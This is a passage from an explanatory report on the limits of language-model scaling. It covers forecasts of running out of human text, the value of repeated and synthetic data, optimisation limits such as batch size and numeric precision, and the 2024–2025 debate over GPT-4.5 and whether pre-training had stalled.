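| 10,000× | 150,000 trillion | 1.8283 | 1.8217 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.8278 | 1.8172 |

The curve bends very gently. After a tenfold increase in computation, the loss of the developer without new text is only 0.0008 higher. The shortage looks more serious when measured in computation, because a developer with unlimited text would reach the floor of 1.828 with about 80 times the starting computation, while the other developer could never get below it. Villalobos and colleagues found much the same with a toy model based on Hoffmann's formula, in which enlarging a model on a fixed 300 trillion tokens improves the loss by at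 most about as much as two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling.

Because E is uncertain, the formula gives little information about the loss at which the curve would level off. At 300 trillion tokens, the data term is only about a third of E's standard error.

The formula also comes from models that read each token once. Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the formula does not distinguish the number of tokens a model reads from the number of different tokens that exist. It also cannot represent overfitting, in which a large model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text.

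The two terms may not be independent either. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. By the formula, cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million should raise every model's loss by the same amount, but in their experiments it raised the larger models' loss more. If the same is true at 300 trillion tokens, a developer who ran out of text would end up with a higher loss than the table suggests.

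### How much text there is

To estimate the size of the web that search engines cover, Villalobos and colleagues looked up how many pages Google reported for each of a hundred words whose frequency they knew from a clean sample of web text. Scaling up gave about 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent range of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The average page in Common Crawl holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated a total of 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

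They checked this against an estimate based on how much people write. They estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and that the accumulated total is about 3,100 trillion. That figure includes private and closed sites, so it is an upper bound.

Much web text is too poor to be useful, and they judged that developers could train on 10 to 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting performance much. They multiplied the remainder by three to five, because a model can train on the same text several times. A fifth of 510 trillion, multiplied by four, is about 400 trillion, their figure for the usable stock in 2028.

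The 300 trillion tokens in the worked example therefore already include repetition. They come from only about 100 trillion distinct good tokens, so adding a further gain from rereading would count that gain twice.

### How the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The largest published training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues found that such sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens becomes 400 trillion in a little over four years. They averaged this projection with another based on the computation developers are likely to afford. At 20 tokens per parameter, the text needed grows with the square root of computation. The combined forecast has a median of 2028 and an 80 percent range of 2026 to 2032.

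Demand for training data grows exponentially, so a tenfold error in the estimated stock moves the date of a shortage by only about 2.6 years. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all the text on closed platforms and in messaging apps would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. They think developers are unlikely to be able to use all of it because of privacy, the law and the number of companies that hold the data.

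The date also depends on what developers want from a model. Many train a smaller model on far more text than under the 20-token rule, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If they use five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule's 20, the stock lasts until 2027, and if they use a hundred times as many, only until 2025. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ten times as many.

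The group's earlier forecast was much more pessimistic. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (November 2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out by mid-2024, with a 90 percent range from mid-2023 to late 2025. A version of the forecast based on computation gave early 2024. They expected low-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2050. Even so, they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow AI scaling by 2040 at only about 20 percent, based on a poll of their own team.

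The 2022 forecast was about right on demand. It implied that training sets would reach 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and they did. That was the whole stock of high-quality text as the group then defined it, but developers did not run out, because the stock was larger than the group had thought. The 2022 study had counted books, scientific papers and a similar amount of web text as high-quality. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that models can learn from the same text more than once raised it by a further factor of two to five.

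Epoch AI's later *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* widens the range further. It adds images, video and audio, and estimates that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. This would be enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations, a range of more than 3,000-fold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concludes that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data as a whole would not.

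According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 quotes the 2024 projection that the text could run out between 2026 and 2032. It is now 2026, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether the forecast has come true. The companies behind GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra did not say how much text they used, so Villalobos and colleagues had to infer it from estimates of computation.

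### Reading the same text again

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how well repeated text substitutes for new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four complete passes (epochs) through 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

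To describe how the benefit fades, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the loss formula with an effective amount of data,

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes and R* is a constant, which they estimated at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, and sixteen passes are worth 10.5. No number of passes is worth more than 16, which would shrink the data term by a factor of 2.8.

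Under this formula, extra passes over the data can stop helping but can never raise the loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), however, models of 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens overfitted after enough passes, and the loss began to rise. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the same in their longest runs, including some with 44 passes, but left it out of their formula because they expected better training methods to prevent it.

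Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the decline more directly. For each of five model sizes, they trained one set of models on fresh text and another on repeated text, then looked up how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh text. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

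If each repeated pass is worth half as much as the first, five passes make the text count for three times its actual amount. Muennighoff's formula gives 4.5 times. The newer result is therefore at the bottom of the threefold to fivefold range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed in their estimate of the stock.

Chai and Xiong also found that the extra loss from repetition, compared with fresh text, grows almost in proportion to

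z = (R − 1) N/U

where R is now the total number of passes. Doubling the model on the same text therefore roughly doubles the penalty. With a billion different tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about 4 for one of 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionately more text, the best number hardly changed for ordinary web pages, though it drifted down for code.

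This suggests a sharper bend than the floor in the table. With 500 million different tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters after about five passes. Within the range they tested, adding computation raises the loss, whether it goes to a larger model or more passes. However, the models were small and trained without weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small and discourages memorising.

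Weight decay makes a large difference. When Xu and colleagues trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens, much stronger weight decay, along with other tuning, lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. They then also trained models to predict the next token with some of the earlier tokens hidden at random. This lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss from 3.347 to 3.317, and they estimate that in general it helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

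The loss formula puts the floor for 100 million tokens at 4.29, well above all of these results. The comparison is rough, because the text was different and Hoffmann's experiments used far more than 100 million tokens. But the floor clearly applies only to text that a model reads once, and careful rereading can bring the loss well below it.

The order of the repeats matters too. In Chai and Xiong's tests, models did far worse when trained on each portion of text several times in a row than when trained on the whole collection before repeating any of it. Repetition also became harmful sooner for code than for prose, and after 16 passes a model trained on code was well below its peak performance, while one trained on books was still at its peak.

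### Filtering and other kinds of data

Filtering leaves less text but can make each token more useful. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 178 billion tokens and kept the quarter that a small model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. A model trained on this quarter for nearly two passes did better on 19 language tasks than one trained on unfiltered text. Removing duplicated passages left 21 billion tokens, and training on them for four passes brought no improvement.

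Villalobos and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which the best model was trained on the best tenth of the original web text, and adding the rest helped no more than repeating that tenth. But their estimate of the stock of text already accounts for filtering, and they expect further gains from it to be modest. One method of selecting text helped about as much as having 20 percent more text.

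Computer code can partly substitute for prose. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of an 84-billion-token training set with Python programs. The model's scores on language tasks did not fall until code made up more than half of the set, and then they fell quickly. The researchers estimate that doubling a text dataset by adding code and then training on everything four times is as good as having eight times as much text, which would shrink the data term in the loss formula by a factor of 2.1. However, they tested the code using task scores, because losses on different kinds of text are not comparable.

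Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images hold the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens and video about 1,350 trillion, counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens. They conclude that this is not enough to prevent a shortage. Epoch AI thinks that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, tripling the data would delay a shortage by about 15 months.

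### Text written by models

Models already write on the scale of the web. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion words a year. Training on such text is a problem because each model learns from a finite sample and produces another finite sample for the next. If a fact appears on average once in the text that one model writes to train the next, there is a 37 percent chance that it doesn't appear at all, in which case the next model cannot learn it or pass it on. Over several generations the rare material disappears and the text becomes more uniform, which researchers call model collapse.

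Villalobos and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Some studies they cite found that repeated training on model output made later output more homogeneous and less realistic, and made the loss fall more slowly with scale. Others found that developers can reduce the damage by keeping human text in the training data, as one would expect if the harm comes from losing rare material. So the danger depends on whether model-written text replaces human text or supplements it.

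Having a model paraphrase existing text is a more cautious approach. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes a formula that converts each repeated or paraphrased token into a fraction of a fresh one, but that fraction is hard to measure. Chai and Xiong report that repeated tokens in that study lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, while their own measurements show the opposite. They attribute the disagreement to inferring the value from a fitted formula. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss greatly changes the inferred amount of text. The curve would also be nearly flat at 300 trillion tokens, so researchers would struggle to measure the value of any substitute there.

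Synthetic data works best where something other than a model can check it. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned geometry entirely from computer-generated problems. Their results could be checked against the rules of the game or of logic, which gave the programs information that did not come from human text.

### Data from models at work on problems

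Developers now apply the same idea to language models. They give a model problems with checkable answers, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, let it make many attempts, and train it to favour the kinds of attempts that succeeded. Epoch AI describes this as using computation to generate data, and expects it to allow training computation to keep growing even if the supply of human data grows much more slowly.

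Epoch AI projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much computation as those of 2025. By the square-root rule, this calls for about 32 times as much text. A developer starting from 15 trillion tokens would need some 470 trillion, more than the estimated stock. If most of the new computation went into solving problems instead, the developer would need much less text.

This kind of training does not remove the floor, because it doesn't aim to predict human text better. Developers judge it by how many problems a model solves, and that curve has its own limits, such as the supply of problems that a computer can check. A model's loss on human text could level off while its abilities in programming or mathematics kept improving. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues were still unsure whether those gains would spread to subjects where a computer can't check the answers.

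### Cause, point and date

The strongest part of this forecast is its cause, a shortage of human-written text. The supply grows slowly while demand has been growing 2.4-fold a year, which cannot continue for long. The shortage would stop the loss curve unless something else replaced the text. Epoch AI expects a replacement, so it does not forecast that AI progress will end when the text runs out.

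The predicted date of the shortage moved from 2024 to 2028 in nineteen months, which makes it look like the weakest part of the forecast. Nearly all of that change came from the estimated amount of text at which the shortage begins, because the estimate of the stock rose thirtyfold, from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, a thirtyfold larger stock lasts 3.9 years longer, almost exactly how far the date moved.

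The point is therefore the weakest of the three. The estimated stock rose because researchers changed their minds about which text is good enough and how many times a model can train on it, and either judgement could change again. The 2022 forecast for text was for a date less than two years away, and it was later corrected by four years.

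## How limits of optimisation would bend the loss curve

A developer with plenty of text and a large enough model can still end up with a higher loss than that model could reach, because training may fail to find the best values for its parameters. This is an optimisation limit, and Hoffmann's loss formula has no term for it. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) points out that Hoffmann and colleagues said only that they had chosen their batch sizes by "well-tested heuristics".

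### Steps and batches

Training starts from random parameter values. The program gives the model a batch of text, measures the loss, and computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with a new batch. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. AdamW is a common optimiser for language models.

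A training run on D tokens in batches of M tokens takes K = D/M steps. Many chips can share the work on one batch, but the steps must run in sequence because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Developers who want to use more chips on the same model therefore usually make the batch larger.

### Gradient noise

A batch is only a sample of the text, so its gradient is the true gradient plus random noise. The variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the batch size. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, asked how much a less noisy gradient is worth. They approximated the loss near the current parameters by a parabola and calculated the improvement from one step of the best length:

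ΔL = ΔLmax / (1 + Mn/M)

ΔLmax is the improvement from a step along the exact gradient. Mn is the gradient noise scale, which in the simplest case is

Mn = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters, and |G|² is the squared length of the true gradient. If the batch is much smaller than Mn, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step. If it is much larger, the gradient is already almost exact, so doubling the batch wastes nearly all the extra computation.

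Over a whole run, this gives the text and the number of steps needed to reach a chosen loss:

D = Dmin (1 + M/Mc)

K = Kmin (1 + Mc/M)

Dmin is the least text needed to reach a given loss, and Kmin is the fewest steps. Their ratio, Mc = Dmin/Kmin, is the critical batch size. A run at this batch size takes twice the minimum text and twice the minimum number of steps.

McCandlish and colleagues tested this on image recognition, language and games. The noise scale, which they could measure during an ordinary run, predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. The critical batch size varied far more, from 20 images for a simple image-compressing network to probably more than 10 million observations for a program that plays the video game Dota 2. It also typically grew tenfold or more during a run, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise does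 not. At a given loss, it hardly depended on the size of the model.

They acknowledged "many unfounded assumptions" in the derivation. For example, it optimises only the next step, which may not be best for the run as a whole.

### How a batch limit lengthens training

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to a model with 302 million parameters. It gives a batch size of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run that uses 20 percent more text than the minimum. For a trillion tokens, the batch is 10 million tokens. By the equation for D above, the critical batch size is five times larger, or 50 million tokens, and the minimum number of steps is 20,000.

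Suppose each step takes ten seconds, and the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch so that this time stays the same.

| Batch (tokens) | Hardware | Text needed (tokens) | Steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1× | 1.02 trillion | 1,020,000 | 118 days |
| 10 million | 10× | 1.2 trillion | 120,000 | 14 days |
| 50 million | 50× | 2 trillion | 40,000 | 4.6 days |
| 500 million | 500× | 11 trillion | 22,000 | 2.5 days |
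| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 20,000 | 2.3 days |

The first tenfold increase in hardware shortens training more than eightfold. The increase from 50 to 500 saves two days but uses more than five times as much text.

Suppose the developer who trained for 14 days wants a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text. This takes 100 times as much computation. The useful batch grows only threefold, since 10^0.47 is about 3, and each token takes ten times as much work, so the developer can effectively use about 30 times as much hardware. The rest of the computation requires more steps, so training takes 47 days. Another such increase brings it to 160 days.

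A developer who wants to finish training in 14 days has to use larger batches. For 10 trillion tokens' worth of learning, the batch must be about 190 million tokens, and the run uses 23 trillion tokens in all. For 100 trillion tokens' worth, the run needs at least about 230,000 steps, almost twice as many as fit into 14 days. No amount of hardware or text would be enough to reach the loss that the formula predicts within that time.

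These figures extrapolate far beyond a fit on a small model, so the dates and batch sizes are illustrations. The important result is that the exponent is below 1, which means the number of steps has to grow with scale.

### Does the useful batch keep growing?

Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of models and measured how much text each batch size needed to reach the same loss. They found that the critical batch size grows as the amount of text raised to the power 0.46, or about 0.5 when they included their largest runs. That is close to Zhang's 0.47, although the two groups used different data, designs and training rules. Both found that the critical batch size hardly depends on model size.

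One of their experiments shows an optimisation limit directly. They trained a model of 610 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter each time, changing only the batch size and the settings that go with it. The loss was 2.563 with batches of 252 passages, 2.592 with 1,008 and 2.891 with 8,064. The last run took 1/32 as many steps as the first, and its loss was 0.33 higher. By the re-estimated Chinchilla formula, training the model on only a fifth as much text would raise the loss by about the same amount.

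Batches can also be too small. With 63 passages the loss was 2.579, whereas the 2018 equations make the smallest batch the most economical with text. Schaipp addresses this with a loss formula that replaces the data term with two others:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

If the number of steps K is fixed, the last term is a floor that neither a larger model nor a larger batch can lower. Fitting the formula to 246 results from published training runs gives a best batch size that grows as D^0.57. Other researchers had found almost the same rule from those runs by trying many batch sizes. The fitted constants imply that γ is only about 0.18, so ten times as many steps would reduce the last term by about a third.

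The formula is a better guide to batch size than to loss. The fit puts E at roughly zero, which would make text perfectly predictable, and fitting a second collection of runs gave quite different constants. Schaipp warns against using the formula to divide computation between model size and training text.

The ceiling may also depend on the training method. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training a small model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The lowest loss varied by no more than 0.004, whereas combining Zhang's formula with the Chinchilla formula suggests that it should have risen by about 0.04. This rough comparison suggests that a better optimiser can raise the ceiling. Schaipp notes similar evidence for the optimiser Muon.

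Another remedy is to start with small batches and enlarge them as the critical size grows during the run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model this way and reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43 percent fewer steps. In the example above, the same saving would cut the 47-day run to 27 days, but the next larger model would again need more steps.

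Developers can also train a smaller model on more text. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that this is often the quickest way to reach a given loss on a limited budget, because more text raises the critical batch size.

### Steps that are too long

A single parameter x with loss ½hx² shows why the learning rate has a limit. The gradient is hx, so a step with learning rate ε changes x to (1 − εh)x. A rate of 1/h takes x to the bottom of the curve in one step. A rate of 2/h takes it to the same height on the other side, and at any higher rate each step ends further from the bottom than it began.

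A model has a vast number of such directions, some much steeper than others, and the steepest limits the learning rate. At a rate of 1/h for the steepest direction, each step in a direction a thousand times flatter closes 0.1 percent of the remaining distance to the bottom, so getting halfway there takes about 700 steps. Training can therefore look finished while the model is still slowly improving.

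This is also why a critical batch size exists. A more accurate gradient allows a longer step, but only up to the length at which the loss would start to rise even without noise.

Bergsma and colleagues found such a limit in language models. Above a certain learning rate, the loss jumped and training never recovered. They could not raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch, so they raised the weight decay instead. This did better at six of the eight batch sizes, but the gain was small. At the largest batch it lowered the loss from 2.923 to 2.891, which reversed less than a tenth of the increase in loss that the large batch had caused.

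The best learning rate usually falls as models grow. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, tuned the peak rate for each model size and settled on 0.008 for 15 million parameters and 0.0004 for a billion. They also took the standard precautions of raising the rate gradually over the first few hundred steps and capping the length of the gradient. They saw no instability at these sizes. Bergsma and colleagues used a rule that lowers the rate as a model gets wider, so that settings found on a small model work on a larger one.

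### Depth and rounding

To work out the gradient for an early layer, the program multiplies the effects of all the layers after it. If each layer shrinks the signal by 10 percent, half a percent of it is left after 50 layers. If each enlarges it by 10 percent, it grows more than a hundredfold. The early layers then learn too slowly or change too much at each step. The usual remedy is for each layer to add a small correction to its input, so that the signal can also pass straight through, and to rescale the values between layers.

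The depth at which these remedies fail varies between networks. Liew and Kato trained language models of up to 30 layers without trouble, but networks in a quantum physics study stopped improving beyond 12 layers.

Rounding erases a training step that is too small for the computer to record. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps only eight significant binary digits. For a parameter of 0.016, the next value it can store is about 0.00012 higher, and a change of less than half that amount is lost. Liew and Kato's largest model had typical starting values of 0.016, and its learning rate fell to 0.00004 by the end of training. AdamW usually changes a parameter by no more than the learning rate, so many of the last steps would have been lost if the program had stored the parameters only in bfloat16.

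The usual remedy is mixed precision, which Liew and Kato used. The program does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but adds up the steps in a 32-bit copy of the weights, where the gap between neighbouring values near 0.016 is about two billionths. An engineer can calculate this limit before training, much as Taur could calculate the lowest threshold voltage. But unlike the thermal voltage, this limit is easy to change, since a finer format needs only more memory and time.

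### Quantum states: no gain beyond 12 layers

Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States*, trained networks of the kind used for language to find the ground state, or lowest-energy state, of grids of tiny interacting magnets. Their measure of error, the V-score, is zero for an exact answer. It fell as a power of the computation used, with an exponent of 1.29 for the easiest grid and 0.40 for the hardest, in which neighbouring magnets pull in conflicting directions.

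Most of their networks had two to eight layers. On one grid they tried up to 20, and the error stopped following the power law beyond 12. If the power law had held, with their exponent of 0.86 for that grid, a 20-layer network would have had about a third less error than a 12-layer one.

Rende and colleagues considered three possible causes of the flattening: the network's design, the number of samples they drew at each step, and the optimisation itself. When they raised the number of samples from 16,384 to 20,480, the curve flattened in the same way. They concluded that sampling was probably not the main cause and that the optimiser was failing to find good solutions in very deep networks.

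The test was fairly weak, because 25 percent more samples reduces random error by only about 11 percent. They also did not vary the optimiser, the width of the layers or the number of steps. If part of the error depends on width, as in Liu and Gore's formula for language models, adding layers alone would eventually stop helping even with perfect training.

They got around the problem by building the grid's symmetries into a network, which was much more accurate. They estimate that their ordinary network would have needed about 40 layers to match it.

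### Language models that had already trained for a long time

Developers often save money by starting from a trained model. Liew and Kato studied this with more than 450 runs on models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They first trained a model on D₁ tokens of web text. They then trained it on D₂ more tokens, either of code or mathematics, or of the same web text after doubling the model's size. One way of doubling it was to stack a copy of its layers on top of the originals.

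They found that the loss after the second stage followed

L = E + A D₁^(−α₁) D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁)

More first-stage text gives the second stage a better start, but it also makes the exponent for D₂ smaller, so each further token helps less. For stacked models, α₂ is 0.119 and α₃ is 0.003. After a billion tokens of first-stage training, ten times as much second-stage text would cut the part of the loss above E by about 12 percent. After 100 billion, the cut would be about 9 percent. For code, the exponent falls only from 0.105 to 0.101. A separate fit for one model size has much larger coefficients, probably because text is measured in a different unit.

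The formula fits well. For one set of stacked models, its typical error was 0.003, compared with 0.008 without the interaction between the two stages and 0.025 for a formula that just adds D₁ and D₂. But it also predicts that a model with less early training will eventually overtake one with more, and Liew and Kato did not see this clearly. Among their largest stacked models, the one with 74 billion first-stage tokens was ahead of the one with 9 billion by 0.008 after 148 billion second-stage tokens, and still ahead by 0.004 after 258 billion. In their smallest models, random variation was too large to tell whether one overtook the other.

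The fitted floor E for web text is 0.041, far below any plausible value, which is another reason for caution. As in the Pythia fits, a floor that is too low makes the fitted exponent too small, and the effect is greatest for models that early training has already brought close to the real floor.

A comparison with models trained from scratch is stronger evidence that reuse itself does harm. Liew and Kato doubled a model of 500 million parameters and compared it with a billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The enlarged model did better at first, but with enough second-stage text the new model overtook it, although the enlarged one had seen more text in total. From fits extended to a model of 100 billion parameters, they estimate that reuse stops helping at about 13 trillion tokens in each stage.

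They also found that models with more early training had larger gradients in the second stage, and took this as a sign that the parameters had settled in a steep region that is hard to leave. Three other measures, including parameter size, showed no clear pattern.

### Finding the cause of a flat curve

Too little text, too small a model, poor optimisation and a loss close to E can all make the curve level off at the same height. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one thing at a time and see whether the loss falls.

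| Suspected cause | Change to make |
|---|---|
| Too few steps | Use smaller batches on the same amount of text |
| Too little text | Replace repeated text with new text, with the same number of steps |
| Model too small | Widen or deepen the model |
| Steps too long, or a poor optimiser | Change the learning rate or the optimiser |
| Rounding | Repeat the last part of the run in a finer number format |
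| Poor starting point | Train the same model from a different start |

An experiment proves an optimisation limit if it trains the same model in a different way, with no more text, and reaches a lower loss. Bergsma's batch experiment does this. Liew and Kato's comparison comes close, but their standard billion-parameter model has 30 layers, while the model they made by stacking two copies of their 500-million-parameter model has 52. They would need to train the 52-layer model from scratch to rule out the difference in shape as the cause.

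Rende and colleagues could run a similar test by adding eight layers to their trained 12-layer network, set at first to pass their input through unchanged, and continuing to train it. If the error fell well below the plateau, the deep network would have been capable of a lower error all along. If it did not, the cause would still be unclear, because the optimiser might have failed again.

They do have one advantage over people who study language, since they know that the lowest possible error is zero. Nobody knows E for text, so a researcher who tries every change in the table without success still can't tell whether the loss has reached its floor or a better optimiser would lower it. If a curve flattens only at the largest scale, testing each change also takes another run that costs about as much as the original.

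## Forecasts that AI scaling would stall, and what followed

Outsiders lack the access and money to run such tests on a leading model, but since late 2024 they have argued about whether AI scaling has reached a limit.

Debates about whether AI scaling will stall often confuse two curves. The loss curve shows how loss falls as developers scale up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The other curve shows measured capability over time, such as scores on programming or mathematics tests. Capability can stall while the loss curve still holds, if developers stop paying for larger runs, and it can keep rising after loss stops falling, if developers find other ways to improve their models. Around 2005, people similarly mistook the end of rising clock speeds for the end of Moore's law.

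### The reports of November 2024

The news site The Information reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* that progress was slowing at OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), employees who tested the company's next model, code-named Orion, found it better than existing models, but the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In coding, Orion might not be reliably better than existing models.

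Bloomberg soon extended the story to Google and Anthropic. Its report, republished by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, said that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. It also said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus, which beat its predecessor by less than expected given its size and cost. The anonymous sources blamed a shortage of new human-made data, especially code, and the high cost of larger models.

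In the Reuters report *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) also cited power shortages and hardware failures. They reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another laboratory, thought the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

Others disagreed at once. An OpenAI employee, in a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, wrote that the traditional scaling laws were "absolutely still a thing" and that the computation a model uses to answer had become a second dimension of scaling. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, called talk of an end to scaling "very premature" in a post that DevX reproduces, partly because developers had barely begun to let models use more computation on each answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more cautious, calling scaling laws "empirical regularities" rather than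 laws of the universe. He said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain.

### Why a smaller step proves little

The reports compared the sizes of improvements but gave no loss figures, and the loss formula predicts smaller improvements. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training computation as the one before. Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, used only about 10 times as much as GPT-4.

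A rough calculation can use Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of GPT-4's computation, about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, with the re-estimated Chinchilla constants and 20 tokens per parameter. The 100-fold increase in computation leading up to GPT-4 lowers the predicted loss from 1.976 to 1.887. The next tenfold increase lowers it only to 1.864. That drop of 0.024 is about a quarter of the previous one and smaller than the standard error of E, the formula's floor. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the formula, but it shows that Orion could have matched the curve exactly and still disappointed its testers.

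Ord makes the same point more starkly in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He says the scaling law has held over many orders of magnitude, but each halving of the error takes a million times as much computation. An exponent of 1/20 gives that figure, since 2²⁰ is about a million, and he probably took the exponent from an older fit that left out the floor, E. With the re-estimated constants, each halving of the error above the floor takes about 49 times as much computation.

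### Sutskever and the one internet

In December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. His reason was that computation keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said it had peaked.

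Sutskever gave a clear cause for the end of pre-training, but no date or amount of text at which it would stop. His forecast was also milder than the headlines, since he expected a change of method and did not forecast a stall in capability. In press coverage that Low (2024) reposted, he said that existing data could still take AI further, and in November he had told Reuters that everyone was looking for the next thing to scale.

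Developers did change their methods, but the supply of text was probably not yet what limited them. Published training sets in 2024 were still far smaller than the estimated stock of good public text. Code and specialist writing were scarcer, which fits the complaints about Orion's programming ability. The Decoder pointed out that data, unlike oil, can be copied, so the real limit is how much a model can learn from it.

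Pre-training has not ended either. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its newest model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The forecast that pre-training "as we know it" would end is still hard to refute, because pre-training is now one of several costly stages.

### GPT-4.5 and its smaller successor

GPT-4.5 was expensive to make and run. An OpenAI engineer quoted in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* said the company had to spread training over several computer clusters. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output text.

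Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and that it saw this as a big disaster. He was inferring OpenAI's view from outside the company.

tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, reached a kinder verdict by calculation. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because they were so close in time, their scores show roughly what extra computation buys when methods stay the same. Extending that relationship from GPT-4 to ten times its computation puts GPT-4.5 on the trend or above it. The test is a little easy to pass, because two years of better methods should have lifted GPT-4.5 above a trend based on computation alone.

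Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows a similar pattern. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4.5 improved on older models of its type, scoring 137.6. That is about 2 points above Epoch's trend line for the type, though Epoch included GPT-4.5 when fitting the line. But two earlier models had scored higher. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 142.7, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8. Both were reasoning models, a newer type that developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering.

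GPT-5 was released in August 2025. Epoch AI judged in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that it had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT had used more than its predecessor. It still scored 12 points higher on the index, which rose faster than before, though some observers took the smaller training run as confirmation that scaling was dead.

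### How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning took over

Developers found two cheaper ways to use computation. One is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the other is letting the finished model reason longer before it answers. A model gains more from longer reasoning if it has had this training.

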